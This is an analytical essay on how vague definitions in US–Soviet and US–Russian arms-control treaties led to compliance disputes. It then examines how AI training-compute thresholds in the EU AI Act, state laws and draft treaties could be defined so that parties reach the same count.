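| First-stage length | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | 6.8 percent | 10 percent, or 5 percent with the gain in throw-weight |
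| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | about 1,200 kg | about 20 percent | 21 percent, with the change in first-stage length |

The Topol-M stayed just inside the limits. Podvig thought the drafters had deliberately shaped the definition so that the Topol-M could pass as a variant, though he did not consider it one. The American commentary gives a different reason for the wide margins, but both explanations could be true.

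Russia's best argument was to compare the RS-24 with the original Topol. Their first stages already differed by more than 5 percent, so the RS-24 needed only a slightly greater throw-weight than the Topol-M to count as new. Because of the rounding rule, its actual throw-weight had to reach 1,225 kilograms, a little more than Podvig suggested. A missile that carried 1,215 kilograms would have had an official throw-weight of 1,200.

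The case against Russia was that the RS-24 should be compared with the Topol-M. If their dimensions were the same, as they appeared to be, the RS-24 was not a new type, regardless of its payload, and its extra warheads broke the treaty. The definition required a comparison with "each type declared previously", which slightly favoured Russia because the Topol-M was officially a variant, not a type. But it did not specify which dimensions to use when one type had two variants.

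Russia could also postpone the question, because a new missile counted as a prototype until its owner had tested more than 20 of them or deployed a launcher. Until then, the owner did not have to assign it a throw-weight or a number of warheads. START I was due to expire in December 2009, and the United States apparently decided not to challenge the RS-24. Podvig found this unsurprising because Washington did not intend to extend the treaty. Russia began deploying the missile in 2010.

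Western analysts still use different labels for the missile. FAS says Russia introduced the SS-27 in two phases, with the Topol-M as the first model, while NTI's *Russia Missile Overview* lists the RS-24 separately as the SS-29.

### What the detail cost

The START talks began in 1982 and took nine years, with a break after the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983. Definitions were among the last things the two sides settled. According to *Engineer Memoirs*, Bush wrote to Gorbachev in July 1991 asking for a representative with the authority to settle the remaining issues, including the exchange of telemetry and the definition of a "new type". Bush described these issues as technical, but Rowny thought that was misleading because one of them was whether to count throw-weight, which he considered the best measure of a missile's capability.

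One disagreement lasted until two days before the signing. The United States believed that the final stage of the SS-N-23, a Soviet submarine missile, released the warheads itself, in which case the stage's weight counted toward throw-weight. The Soviet Union insisted that a separate device released them. On July 29 the Americans accepted the Soviet calculation for that missile but announced that they might contest it for any later missile of similar design. Like the American statement on heavy missiles in 1972, the announcement did not bind the Soviet Union, but this time the two governments had at least agreed on a figure for the existing missile.

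The treaty also took a lot of work to carry out. It provided for 82 types of notification and 12 types of on-site inspection, according to a summary hosted by FAS. The agreed equipment list allowed an American inspection team ten plumb bobs, five 30-metre measuring tapes and one suitcase. More detail also meant more chances for error, and the data base swapped the designations of two versions of the Bison bomber.

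Precise margins encourage engineers to design up to them. The Topol-M's throw-weight of about 1,200 kilograms was the largest that Russia could declare without exceeding the 21 percent limit on growth, since the next figure under the rounding rule was 1,250. But if Podvig is right about the drafting, negotiators also fitted the margin to a missile that one side already planned. A rival can plan for either more easily than for a limit that isn't clearly defined.

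The treaty created the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission to keep all this text usable. Unlike the Standing Consultative Commission, it had express authority to change the treaty's protocols without a formal amendment, provided the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. The U.S. Department of Defense lists 55 of the commission's agreements. Many were administrative, such as approving a new aircraft to carry inspectors. Others updated the definitions as the weapons changed, including one that changed the size criteria for inspections because of the Topol-M. The commission probably could not have changed the margins for a new type this way, because those margins affected what each country could build.

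Even with a commission, a precise definition could lack a method of measurement. START I set a 10 percent margin for launch-weight, and if one side called a missile new on that basis, the other had a right to have it weighed. But the treaty left the weighing procedure for later. In October 1996, more than five years after the signing, the parties agreed only to settle one within a year of either side proposing it.

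### When is a launcher "incapable"?

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives the treaty's limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, instead of assigning a fixed number to each type. A country could therefore add warheads to a missile without having to show that the missile was new, as long as it stayed within the warhead limit. The treaty still assigned bombers a fixed number, one warhead each.

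Both countries could reduce their totals by converting weapons so that they could no longer serve a nuclear role. The United States converted some of its B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons and disabled some of the launch tubes on its missile submarines. From 2018 Russia objected that it could not confirm that these bombers and tubes were incapable of nuclear use, and said the United States had improperly removed them from the count. The United States answered that its conversions met the treaty's requirements and that the treaty did not require them to be irreversible.

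"Incapable" can mean that a launcher cannot fire a missile in its present state, as the United States read it, or that nobody could restore it, as Russia did. The American reading is more workable because a country with enough time and money can reverse almost any conversion short of destruction. But Russia's concern was reasonable if the United States could undo the work quickly without inspectors being able to tell. A rule could have addressed both governments' concerns by stating how long restoration must take or which parts the owner must destroy.

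In one similar case, START I had used visible events to determine when a missile silo converted for a different type of missile counted under the new type. The count changed as soon as the owner installed the new missile or a training model, or put the silo door back. START I also required that the silo be unable to launch the old missile.

### When is a weapon a "new kind"?

A "new type" was another missile in a category the treaty already limited, while a "new kind" of strategic arm was a weapon outside those categories. New START let either party bring up such a weapon for discussion in the treaty's joint commission, but it did not define "new kind" or require the owner to stop work during the talks.

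The United States and Russia disagreed about how New START applied to two Russian weapons that Putin announced in 2018: Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The United States argued that they were new kinds of strategic arms because Russia was designing them to deliver nuclear weapons over intercontinental distances. Russia replied that the treaty did not cover them because they did not fit its definitions.

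Russia was right that the existing limits did not apply, because neither a torpedo nor a cruise missile is a ballistic missile. But this does not answer the American argument, because a weapon that already fitted the definitions would not be a new kind. The treaty's purpose was a reason to at least discuss the two weapons, but Russia was not obliged to agree to count them.

START I had left the same uncertainty about glide vehicles, which are launched by a rocket and then glide toward the target. According to an American analysis of the treaty's agreed statements, also on the FAS website, these vehicles "might be considered new kinds of strategic offensive arms", depending on their characteristics. Russia deployed a glide vehicle called Avangard on SS-19 missiles and showed the system to American inspectors in 2019. New START already limited SS-19s, so the two governments could count the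 missiles without agreeing on what kind of weapon the glider was.

### After New START

New START's most serious compliance dispute had little to do with definitions. On January 31, 2023, the State Department accused Russia of breaching the treaty by suspending inspections and cancelling talks, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Rejects U.S. Claim of New START Violations* (2023). The department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the warhead limit. The Russian ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, blamed Washington and said Russia remained committed to the treaty. Three weeks later Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits.

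The treaty expired in February 2026, ending the duties to exchange data, give notifications and accept inspections. Russia had promised to keep to the limits as long as the United States did, but this was a political commitment, like the one that followed SALT II. Neither government now has to tell the other how many warheads a missile carries, and satellites cannot see inside a missile to count them. American critics have continued to examine Russia's compliance with New START, and in June 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published a collection that included papers on the subject.

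The disagreement about converted weapons also affects what the Russian promise means. The United States could leave its converted bombers and submarine tubes out of the total and count itself within the old ceiling of 800, while Russia could include them and conclude that the United States is above it. The joint commission that could have discussed the difference ended with the treaty.

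## Did vague wording cause the disputes?

Vague wording caused some of these disputes. In others, one government probably broke a clear rule and then used a vaguer part of the text to defend itself. Scholars disagree about which happens more often in treaty disputes generally, and about how much of the vagueness is deliberate.

### Ambiguity or weak enforcement?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assumed that governments generally try to comply with their treaties, and conceded that statistics could neither prove nor disprove this. They argued that governments rarely set out to break treaties, and that apparent violations often come from ambiguous language, a government's inability to do what it promised, or the time that large changes take. The Soviet Union's lateness in dismantling 41 launchers is an example of delay. But either superpower could refrain from building a missile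 or a radar, so of these explanations only ambiguity could account for most of the arms disputes.

They thought it useful to treat ambiguity as a legal defence as well as a cause of disputes. A government accused of a violation answers that the text allows its conduct, and if the other side accepts this, there was no violation. They considered all the annual American charges against the Soviet Union open to argument, except the one about Krasnoyarsk. That seems too generous to the Soviet Union on the SS-25, which was probably illegal.

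Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that a good compliance record may only show that treaties ask for little. They imagined a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more punishment it takes to prevent cheating.

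They illustrated this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. If one cheats on an agreement to cut tariffs, the other retaliates by raising its own for a time. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if the cheater expects two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and do not carry over to missiles, but deeper arms cuts should likewise require the threat of longer retaliation.

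By this standard, the SALT agreements were shallow. The Interim Agreement froze ICBM launchers when the United States had none under construction, and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. Downs and colleagues calculated that SALT II would have let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. But a shallow treaty can still restrict something a government badly wants. SALT II did this by allowing only one new type of ICBM, a limit the Soviet Union probably broke.

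Their best historical evidence against the ambiguity explanation is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. The treaty did leave "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it harder to judge what Japan was building on its Pacific islands. But the parties also cheated on the size of their ships, where the terms were clear. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 percent bigger than Japan had announced.

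Humphrey had made a similar argument about SALT in 1980. He thought good intelligence was useless if the United States did not protest what it found, and that American power to enforce an agreement depended on the military balance, which he believed was moving in Moscow's favour. The Krasnoyarsk case partly supports the first point but not the second. The Soviet Union agreed to demolish the radar after the United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while it stood. The United States had leverage because Moscow wanted the treaty, although Soviet politics had also changed by then.

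### Vague on purpose

Some ambiguity is deliberate. *Exploiting Treaty Ambiguity* (Park and Konken, 2022) uses the usual term, "constructive ambiguity", for defining a treaty's terms in words that the drafters know to be ambiguous. Chayes and Chayes wrote that when negotiators foresee a problem they cannot solve, they may hide it with a formula that "can mean what each party wants it to mean".

The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) went further about SALT I, arguing that the ambiguities were deliberate and came from Soviet interests in weapons "under development or soon to be tested". The SS-19 fits this well. Moscow refused a definition shortly before the missile's first flight test and accepted one in 1975, when the two sides could write it around a missile already in service.

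The United States also wanted some of the wording to be vague. American negotiators avoided the word "telemetry" for years to protect intelligence secrets, and Graybeal preferred general language on tests "in an ABM mode". Neither side could define missile defences that nobody had invented yet.

*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) points out that negotiators often reserve flexible language for controversial subjects. If vague terms are followed by more disputes, it is therefore hard to tell whether the cause is the vagueness or the disagreement that led negotiators to choose it.

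Gaps that the drafters probably left by accident can help separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of an existing disagreement. The 1972 rule on silos did not specify which dimensions the 15 percent applied to, and Gromyko offered a clearer rule within about three years. The INF Treaty's definition of a cruise missile did not exclude armed drones. Russia complained about this, but the complaint never became very important. Two examples cannot prove much, but they suggest that a gap does less damage when the parties are not already fighting over the subject.

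### Eight disputes compared

The table compares the main disputes. The Soviet Union or Russia is the accused government in every row except the one on Agreed Statement D, where the United States is.

| Dispute | Did one side refuse a clearer text? | Would a clearer text have forbidden the conduct? | Did the accused government think it was complying? | Could the other side measure the disputed fact? |
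|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-19 | yes | yes | probably | roughly, after about two years |
| SS-25 | no, the 5 percent rule was already exact | the existing rule did, if the American estimate was right | unclear | only by estimate |
| Encrypted telemetry | no, the United States expected a refusal and did not propose a full ban | yes | unclear, and doubtful by 1987 | it could detect encryption but not read the data |
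| Krasnoyarsk radar | none known | the existing rule already did | no, at least one official knew by 1986 | yes for location and direction, no for purpose |
| SA-5 radar | the Soviet Union did not answer the American definition | unclear, because that definition exempted some radars | it said so | yes for the signal, no for purpose |
| Agreed Statement D | yes | yes, for tests in space | its officials disagreed | only in part |
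| 9M729 | none known | the existing rule did, if the American account is right | probably not | the United States said it had |
| RS-26 | no, the United States explained its reading only to its own senators | perhaps, for one flight | probably | yes for distance, less so for payload |

The ambiguity explanation works best for the disputes over the SS-19 and Agreed Statement D. In both cases the United States proposed a stricter text, the Soviet Union resisted it, and the two governments signed something weaker, which only postponed a disagreement they already had. The Soviet Union benefited from the gap it had insisted on in the SS-19 case. With Agreed Statement D, the Reagan administration tried to use a gap that the Soviet Union had helped to create, and Moscow ended up defending the strict reading. A government that keeps a term vague therefore risks having its rival exploit it.

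The dispute over Statement D also shows that general wording can be clearer than a specific list. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, asked 450 law students and lawyers to write advice on an imaginary treaty that limited satellites. Some read a version with narrow technical definitions, and others read one with broader terms. When the satellite had an unfamiliar kind of orbit, readers of the narrow text usually concluded that the treaty allowed it, while readers of the broad text tended to think it was restricted. It made little difference whether they were advising a neutral registrar or the government that had invented the satellite.

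The ABM Treaty defined a missile defence both by a list of components, which Sofaer relied on, and by a broad function, which his critics relied on. Canfil's result suggests that Sofaer's case would have been weaker without the list. But Canfil's participants were competing for prizes in a writing contest, and government lawyers with a weapons programme to defend might be less restrained.

Krasnoyarsk was different because the Soviet Union broke a clear rule and cited the exemption for space tracking as an excuse. A tighter exemption would have removed that excuse sooner, but the Soviet Union might have built the radar anyway.

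An undefined term may have contributed even to the Krasnoyarsk dispute. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand along the "periphery" but did not say how wide that was. Before Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union put radars of an earlier design, the Pechora type, as far as 400 kilometres from its border. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that Moscow was testing how far it could go, and that the lack of an American reaction encouraged it to build the next radar 700 kilometres inland. If so, both the vague word and the weak enforcement contributed. A limit in kilometres would have given the United States a reason to object earlier, but the United States would still have had to raise the objection.

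Vague wording probably didn't cause the 9M729 dispute, just as it didn't cause the Krasnoyarsk one. The range limit was exact, and the exception for naval missiles helped Russia mainly by making its early tests look legal. Enforcement then failed as Downs and colleagues would expect. The main American penalty was to leave the treaty, which also let Russia deploy the missile legally.

In the disputes over the SS-25 and encrypted telemetry, the two governments lacked shared facts. A more exact percentage would not have helped the United States weigh an SS-13 or read an encrypted channel. The RS-26 gives the least support to either theory of noncompliance, since Russia appears to have stayed within the treaty's text. American officials had noticed the gap in the text in 1988 and left it open.

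These eight disputes are the ones that became famous, so they are a biased sample of treaty terms that leaves out vague terms nobody fought over. Chayes and Chayes cite, for example, the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding document, whose members promise in very general language to build up their capacity to resist attack. The treaty has lasted since 1949, but its members are allies and had less reason than the superpowers to read each other's obligations with suspicion.

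### Should the United States have insisted in 1972?

A strict definition of "heavy" would have barred the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation gives its volume as about 100 cubic metres, about 45 percent more than the SS-11's 69. Even a definition that allowed generous growth, such as the 15 percent allowed for silos, would have barred it by a wide margin. It is unclear whether Moscow would have signed an agreement with such a definition.

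The Nixon administration answered that an imperfect agreement was better than none. Van Cleave (1972), in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, summarized this case to the Senate Armed Services Committee before arguing against it. Officials said the agreements would stop the Soviet build-up and lead to better agreements. They projected that without them, the Soviet Union would build 1,000 more ICBMs in five years and expand its fleet of modern missile submarines to more than 90, compared with the 62 allowed by the Interim Agreement.

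If that projection was right, the United States got a good bargain. It accepted bigger missiles in existing silos in exchange for preventing a large increase in the number of missiles. Graybeal's explanation of the Soviet refusal also supports the administration.

Van Cleave, a professor who had advised the American delegation until 1971, did not believe the projection. He noted that officials had repeatedly predicted that Soviet missile construction would soon level off, and predicted a surge only once they had an agreement to defend. He thought the greater danger was improvements to existing Soviet forces, which the agreement did little to stop. He also objected to comparing the agreement with a hypothetical future. When the talks opened in 1969, the two countries had about the same number of ICBM launchers, and the American position had worsened while they negotiated.

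His testimony supports both sides. He acknowledged that the Soviet Union had "rebuffed" US attempts to get better agreements, which makes it less likely that one more demand would have succeeded. But he also recalled that the Soviet Union had wanted a separate agreement on missile defences. So the United States could have refused to sign the ABM Treaty until Moscow accepted a definition, though it would have risked losing limits that it wanted too.

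If the United States had insisted on its definition, there would therefore probably have been no agreement on offensive weapons in May 1972. Holding out might have led to a better agreement later, but by then the SS-19 would have been closer to deployment and harder for Moscow to give up. The 1972 agreement ran for only five years, so the United States was not conceding the issue permanently.

A looser definition might have been possible in 1972. The American side had heard informally that a missile midway in size between the SS-11 and the SS-9 was coming. It could have proposed a limit just above the size of that missile, the SS-19, which would have let the Soviet Union keep it but prevented further growth. SALT II did roughly this seven years later. In 1972, however, Moscow would have had to reveal the size of a missile it had not yet tested, and Nixon would have had to tell Congress that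 he was allowing a much bigger light missile.

The critics have a stronger case about how the administration presented the agreement. The administration could have signed the same text and told senators plainly that it allowed a missile between the two sizes. Van Cleave asked for something close to this. He expected the Senate to approve the agreements whatever he said, but wanted senators to understand the risks when they did so and to fund American weapons programmes as insurance.

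### When vagueness helped

An unclear rule sometimes made it easier for a government to change its behaviour. The Soviet Union stopped using the SA-5 radar during missile tests without having to admit a violation. The Standing Consultative Commission then spent three years working out a definition of "tested in an ABM mode". If the 1972 text had clearly forbidden the activity, the United States would have had to choose between formally accusing the Soviet Union of a violation and ignoring it.

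Chayes and Chayes count the American silo shelters as a deliberate test of the rule against concealment, comparable to the Soviet radars far from the border. They add that each superpower seems to have expected some testing of this kind from the other. The United States eventually stopped using the shelters.

Vague terms also let a government continue a disputed programme without openly leaving the treaty. After Congress held the Reagan administration to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, the Defense Department set up a legal unit to review every planned test of its space-based defences. The treaty did not define exactly when a device counted as a "component" of a missile defence. The unit approved devices that could not do the job of a real component, often because the designers had limited their power. According to Chayes and Chayes, the lawyers applied their rules conscientiously,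 but the rules were secret and outsiders could not necessarily see the limits. Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

Quiet settlement worked best when the stakes were low. The United States did not think the Kamchatka radar was strategically significant, and the Soviet Union may already have had the data it wanted from the SA-5. The commission did not settle the disputes over the SS-19, the SS-25 or the Krasnoyarsk radar, all of which Moscow was determined to keep at the time. To settle a dispute, the two sides also needed a place to talk and some trust that the other would answer questions.

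Some analysts now want to rely on ambiguity more openly. Since New START expired, Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, have proposed "disciplined ambiguity", according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's *Disciplined ambiguity replaces binding treaties in new nuclear arms control proposal*. Governments would endorse approximate totals instead of legally binding ceilings, exchange data, and make public statements about their forces. The data exchanges would be the hardest part to secure through goodwill alone. The United States and the Soviet Union could live with some vague terms in the 1970s partly because they had a commission that met at least twice a year. The United States and Russia no longer have a treaty that obliges them to hold such meetings.

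## How can training compute be defined so that two parties get the same count?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. The European Union, three American states and several draft treaties use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. As with throw-weight, the owner can calculate it, but a rival has to estimate it from outside. Existing laws settle how to treat the biggest items, such as fine-tuning, but they leave enough undefined that two honest engineers could put the same model on different sides of a threshold.

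### Why rules use compute

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers begin with pre-training, which uses very large amounts of data to give the model broad knowledge, and then improve it in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two common post-training methods: fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones.

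More training compute generally produces a more capable model, so lawmakers use it as a rough sign of possible danger. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call compute thresholds simple and clean, "albeit imprecise". Developers have to reserve computing capacity before training starts, so they know early how much compute a model will use, and a regulator can act before there is a finished model to test.

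Large training runs also leave physical traces. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They propose that governments find these chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Locating a data centre shows that the chips exist, just as photographing a missile silo shows that the silo exists, but an inspector still needs to learn what the chips computed.

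### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its "cumulative" training compute exceeds this threshold, and the developer must then assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward the total. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

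The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which indicates that a model is general-purpose if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the small models it had used as examples were academic research projects that the act was not meant to cover.

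California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the definitions in New York's RAISE Act with the same wording. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

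Illinois copied the definition into SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted version kept the threshold. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Draft treaties tend to set lower compute limits than rules that only require paperwork, because the treaties would ban large training runs. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose two thresholds for an agreement led by the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, lists others at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training or also post-training and everyday use.

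| Threshold | Where it appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | training needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | European Commission guidelines | the model probably counts as general-purpose |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | training is banned |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | the law presumes high-impact capabilities |
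| 10²⁶ operations | California, New York, Illinois | the developer must publish safety information |

### A worked example

For an ordinary "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission's guidelines give this estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, a forward pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and takes about four more operations per parameter. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations.

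Suppose a developer does the following:

1. It trains a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. This takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold.
2. It uses the model to generate 5 × 10¹² more tokens, which takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. It trains the model on those tokens, which takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30 percent above the threshold. A developer who planned all three steps would have to notify the Commission before finishing the first, because the guidelines call for developers to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training begins.

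Now suppose the developer keeps only a tenth of what the model generates. To end up with 5 × 10¹² tokens, it has to generate 5 × 10¹³, which takes 10²⁵ FLOP. The total rises to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost half of it used to generate data. The Commission counts all of this compute, and gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten.

The formula can overstate compute for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. If a model has 10¹² parameters but uses a tenth of them on each token, putting the full number into the formula gives about ten times the true figure. The guidelines account for this with a more general method that multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. If a treaty included only the short formula, the parties could disagree about whether "parameters" means all of them or only those used on each token.

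### What the texts settle

| Item | European Commission guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | counts, but scoring is unclear | counts, with no detail |
| Generated training data | counts unless the data is public | not mentioned |
| Training the larger model in distillation | does not count | not mentioned |
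| Abandoned runs | do not count if people only learned from them | not mentioned |
| Merged models | the training of all the merged parameters counts | not mentioned |
| Number precision | every operation counts equally | no weighting by precision |
| Several sites | add up the hardware | not mentioned |
| Several firms | a separate test for the firm that modifies a model | unclear |

The guidelines also contain a general rule that developers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This rule can cover methods not yet invented, but it leaves two parties less certain about what to count than a list would. The state laws use an even broader phrase, "material modifications", and do not define "material".

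### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A small amount of fine-tuning barely changes a model's general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain, of about 2 percent, once it uses 14.4 percent as much compute as the original training. They recommend counting it only above 15 percent. The EU and the states count all of the developer's own fine-tuning, which is simpler and leaves no second threshold to dispute.

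Reinforcement learning is harder to count because it has three steps that use compute. The model produces many attempts at a task, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters in response. The adjustments clearly count, and the attempts should count under the Commission's general rule, since the model could not improve without them.

The EU guidelines exempt the compute used to *train* a separate reward model, which scores the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but do not address the compute used to *run* it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes a developer that used 32 extra chips throughout each stage of reinforcement learning to run a language model as the judge. The developer included these chips in its EU calculation as a separate block of hardware. That seems the better reading of the general rule,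 but another developer could leave them out and cite the exemption for reward models.

### Generated data and distillation

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from the rest of the internet. This is reasonable for data someone else published, but it also lets a developer lower its own total by publishing data it generated. A developer that spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training and 4 × 10²⁴ on generating data is over the EU threshold if it keeps the data private, and under it if the data is public. The guidelines do not specify whether publication has to come before training. A treaty could avoid the problem by counting the compute for any data the developer generated itself, whether or not the data is public.

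The state laws do not settle whether to count the compute used to generate data. This work is not obviously part of the "training run", and it does not modify a model. One developer could reasonably include it while another left it out.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it acquires some of the larger one's ability. Under the EU guidelines, the developer of the small model has to count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the outputs are public, but not the compute used to train the large model. So a developer could train a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP and distil it into a small one with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the small one would fall below the EU threshold.

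Counting the large model's training in full would be too strict, because almost any small model distilled from a frontier system would then exceed the threshold. As a middle option, Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for the savings from reusing an existing model, which they estimate can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. If a regulator applied the full factor, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a developer could reasonably argue that its own saving was smaller, since ten is the top of their estimate.

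New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this provision. The amendment also removed a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute. That made the count easier to agree on, since prices differ between countries and over time, but the loss of the distillation provision left a gap in the law's coverage of distilled models.

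The gap matters more between rival countries. A developer can distil a competitor's model by sending it questions and collecting the answers. To work out how much compute the answers took, the developer needs that model's parameter count, which companies often keep secret.

### Abandoned runs and merged models

Developers abandon many of the training runs they start. The Commission doesn't count compute used for exploratory research that only taught people something, or for failed experiments in generating data "whose results are discarded". It does count compute used to generate discarded samples if the developer used others from the same set. A developer that generates ten batches of data and discards nine could therefore describe this as one selection process and count all the compute, or as nine failed experiments and one success and count only a tenth.

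A similar question arises when a large training run crashes and engineers return to an earlier saved copy and repeat part of the work. The guidelines do not cover whether to count the lost work, whose changes to the parameters are not in the finished model. A treaty could count every operation from the start of the run. This would slightly overstate the total, but the two sides would not have to argue about which hours were wasted.

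A developer can also combine the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them. The Commission includes the training compute of all the combined parameters, so merging two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule is less clear if both models started from the same base. Suppose the base took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each version took another 5 × 10²³. The merged model's total is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the base counts once and 1.7 × 10²⁵ if it counts twice. Counting it once makes more sense, because the developer performed those operations only once, but the text does not specify this.

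The same rule applies when a developer starts a new model from the parameters of an old one. This closes most of a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos had found a few months earlier, in which a developer expands a small trained model into a bigger one and counts only the compute from the second stage of training.

### Counting from the hardware

Instead of using the model's design, a developer may calculate compute from its chips:

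training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, training took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35 percent, it would be 4.6 × 10²³. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the hours can calculate a ceiling, but needs the developer's records for a more accurate figure.

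This calculation depends on precision, the number of bits used for each number. Chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second when precision is halved. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the precision, so a developer who switches to lower precision can reach the threshold sooner on the same chips. An inspector who assumes the wrong precision could be off by a factor of two. The state laws expressly include integer operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones, which could matter if developers start training with integers.

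The two methods can also give different counts when both are applied correctly. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them adds roughly one forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission excludes these repeated operations, but an estimate based on chip usage includes them, so it comes out a third higher unless the developer corrects for them.

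The guidelines accept an estimate if the developer believes it to be accurate within 30 percent. A developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. Only a report below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ or above 1.43 × 10²⁵ establishes which side of the EU threshold the model is on. The United States had the same problem when it compared the SS-25 with an old missile it had never weighed. This uncertainty is tolerable when a developer above the threshold has to notify the European Commission. Under a treaty that banned training above the threshold, a government could exceed the limit by 30 percent and still say it had counted in good faith.

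### Several sites, several firms

Splitting a training run among data centres makes it harder to detect but does not change the EU total, since the developer adds up all the hardware it used. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the Commission's speed and utilisation figures, 16 such chips would take about 15 days to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. A hundred such clusters could reach 10²⁴ in 15 days if the developer could train one model across them over ordinary network connections. The limit on clusters therefore needs a rule that adds up compute across sites.

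The Commission's guidelines set out when a modified model counts as a new one. Everything the original developer does after the start of the main pre-training run belongs to the same model, so the developer cannot reset the count by renaming it. A different firm becomes responsible for the modified model if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

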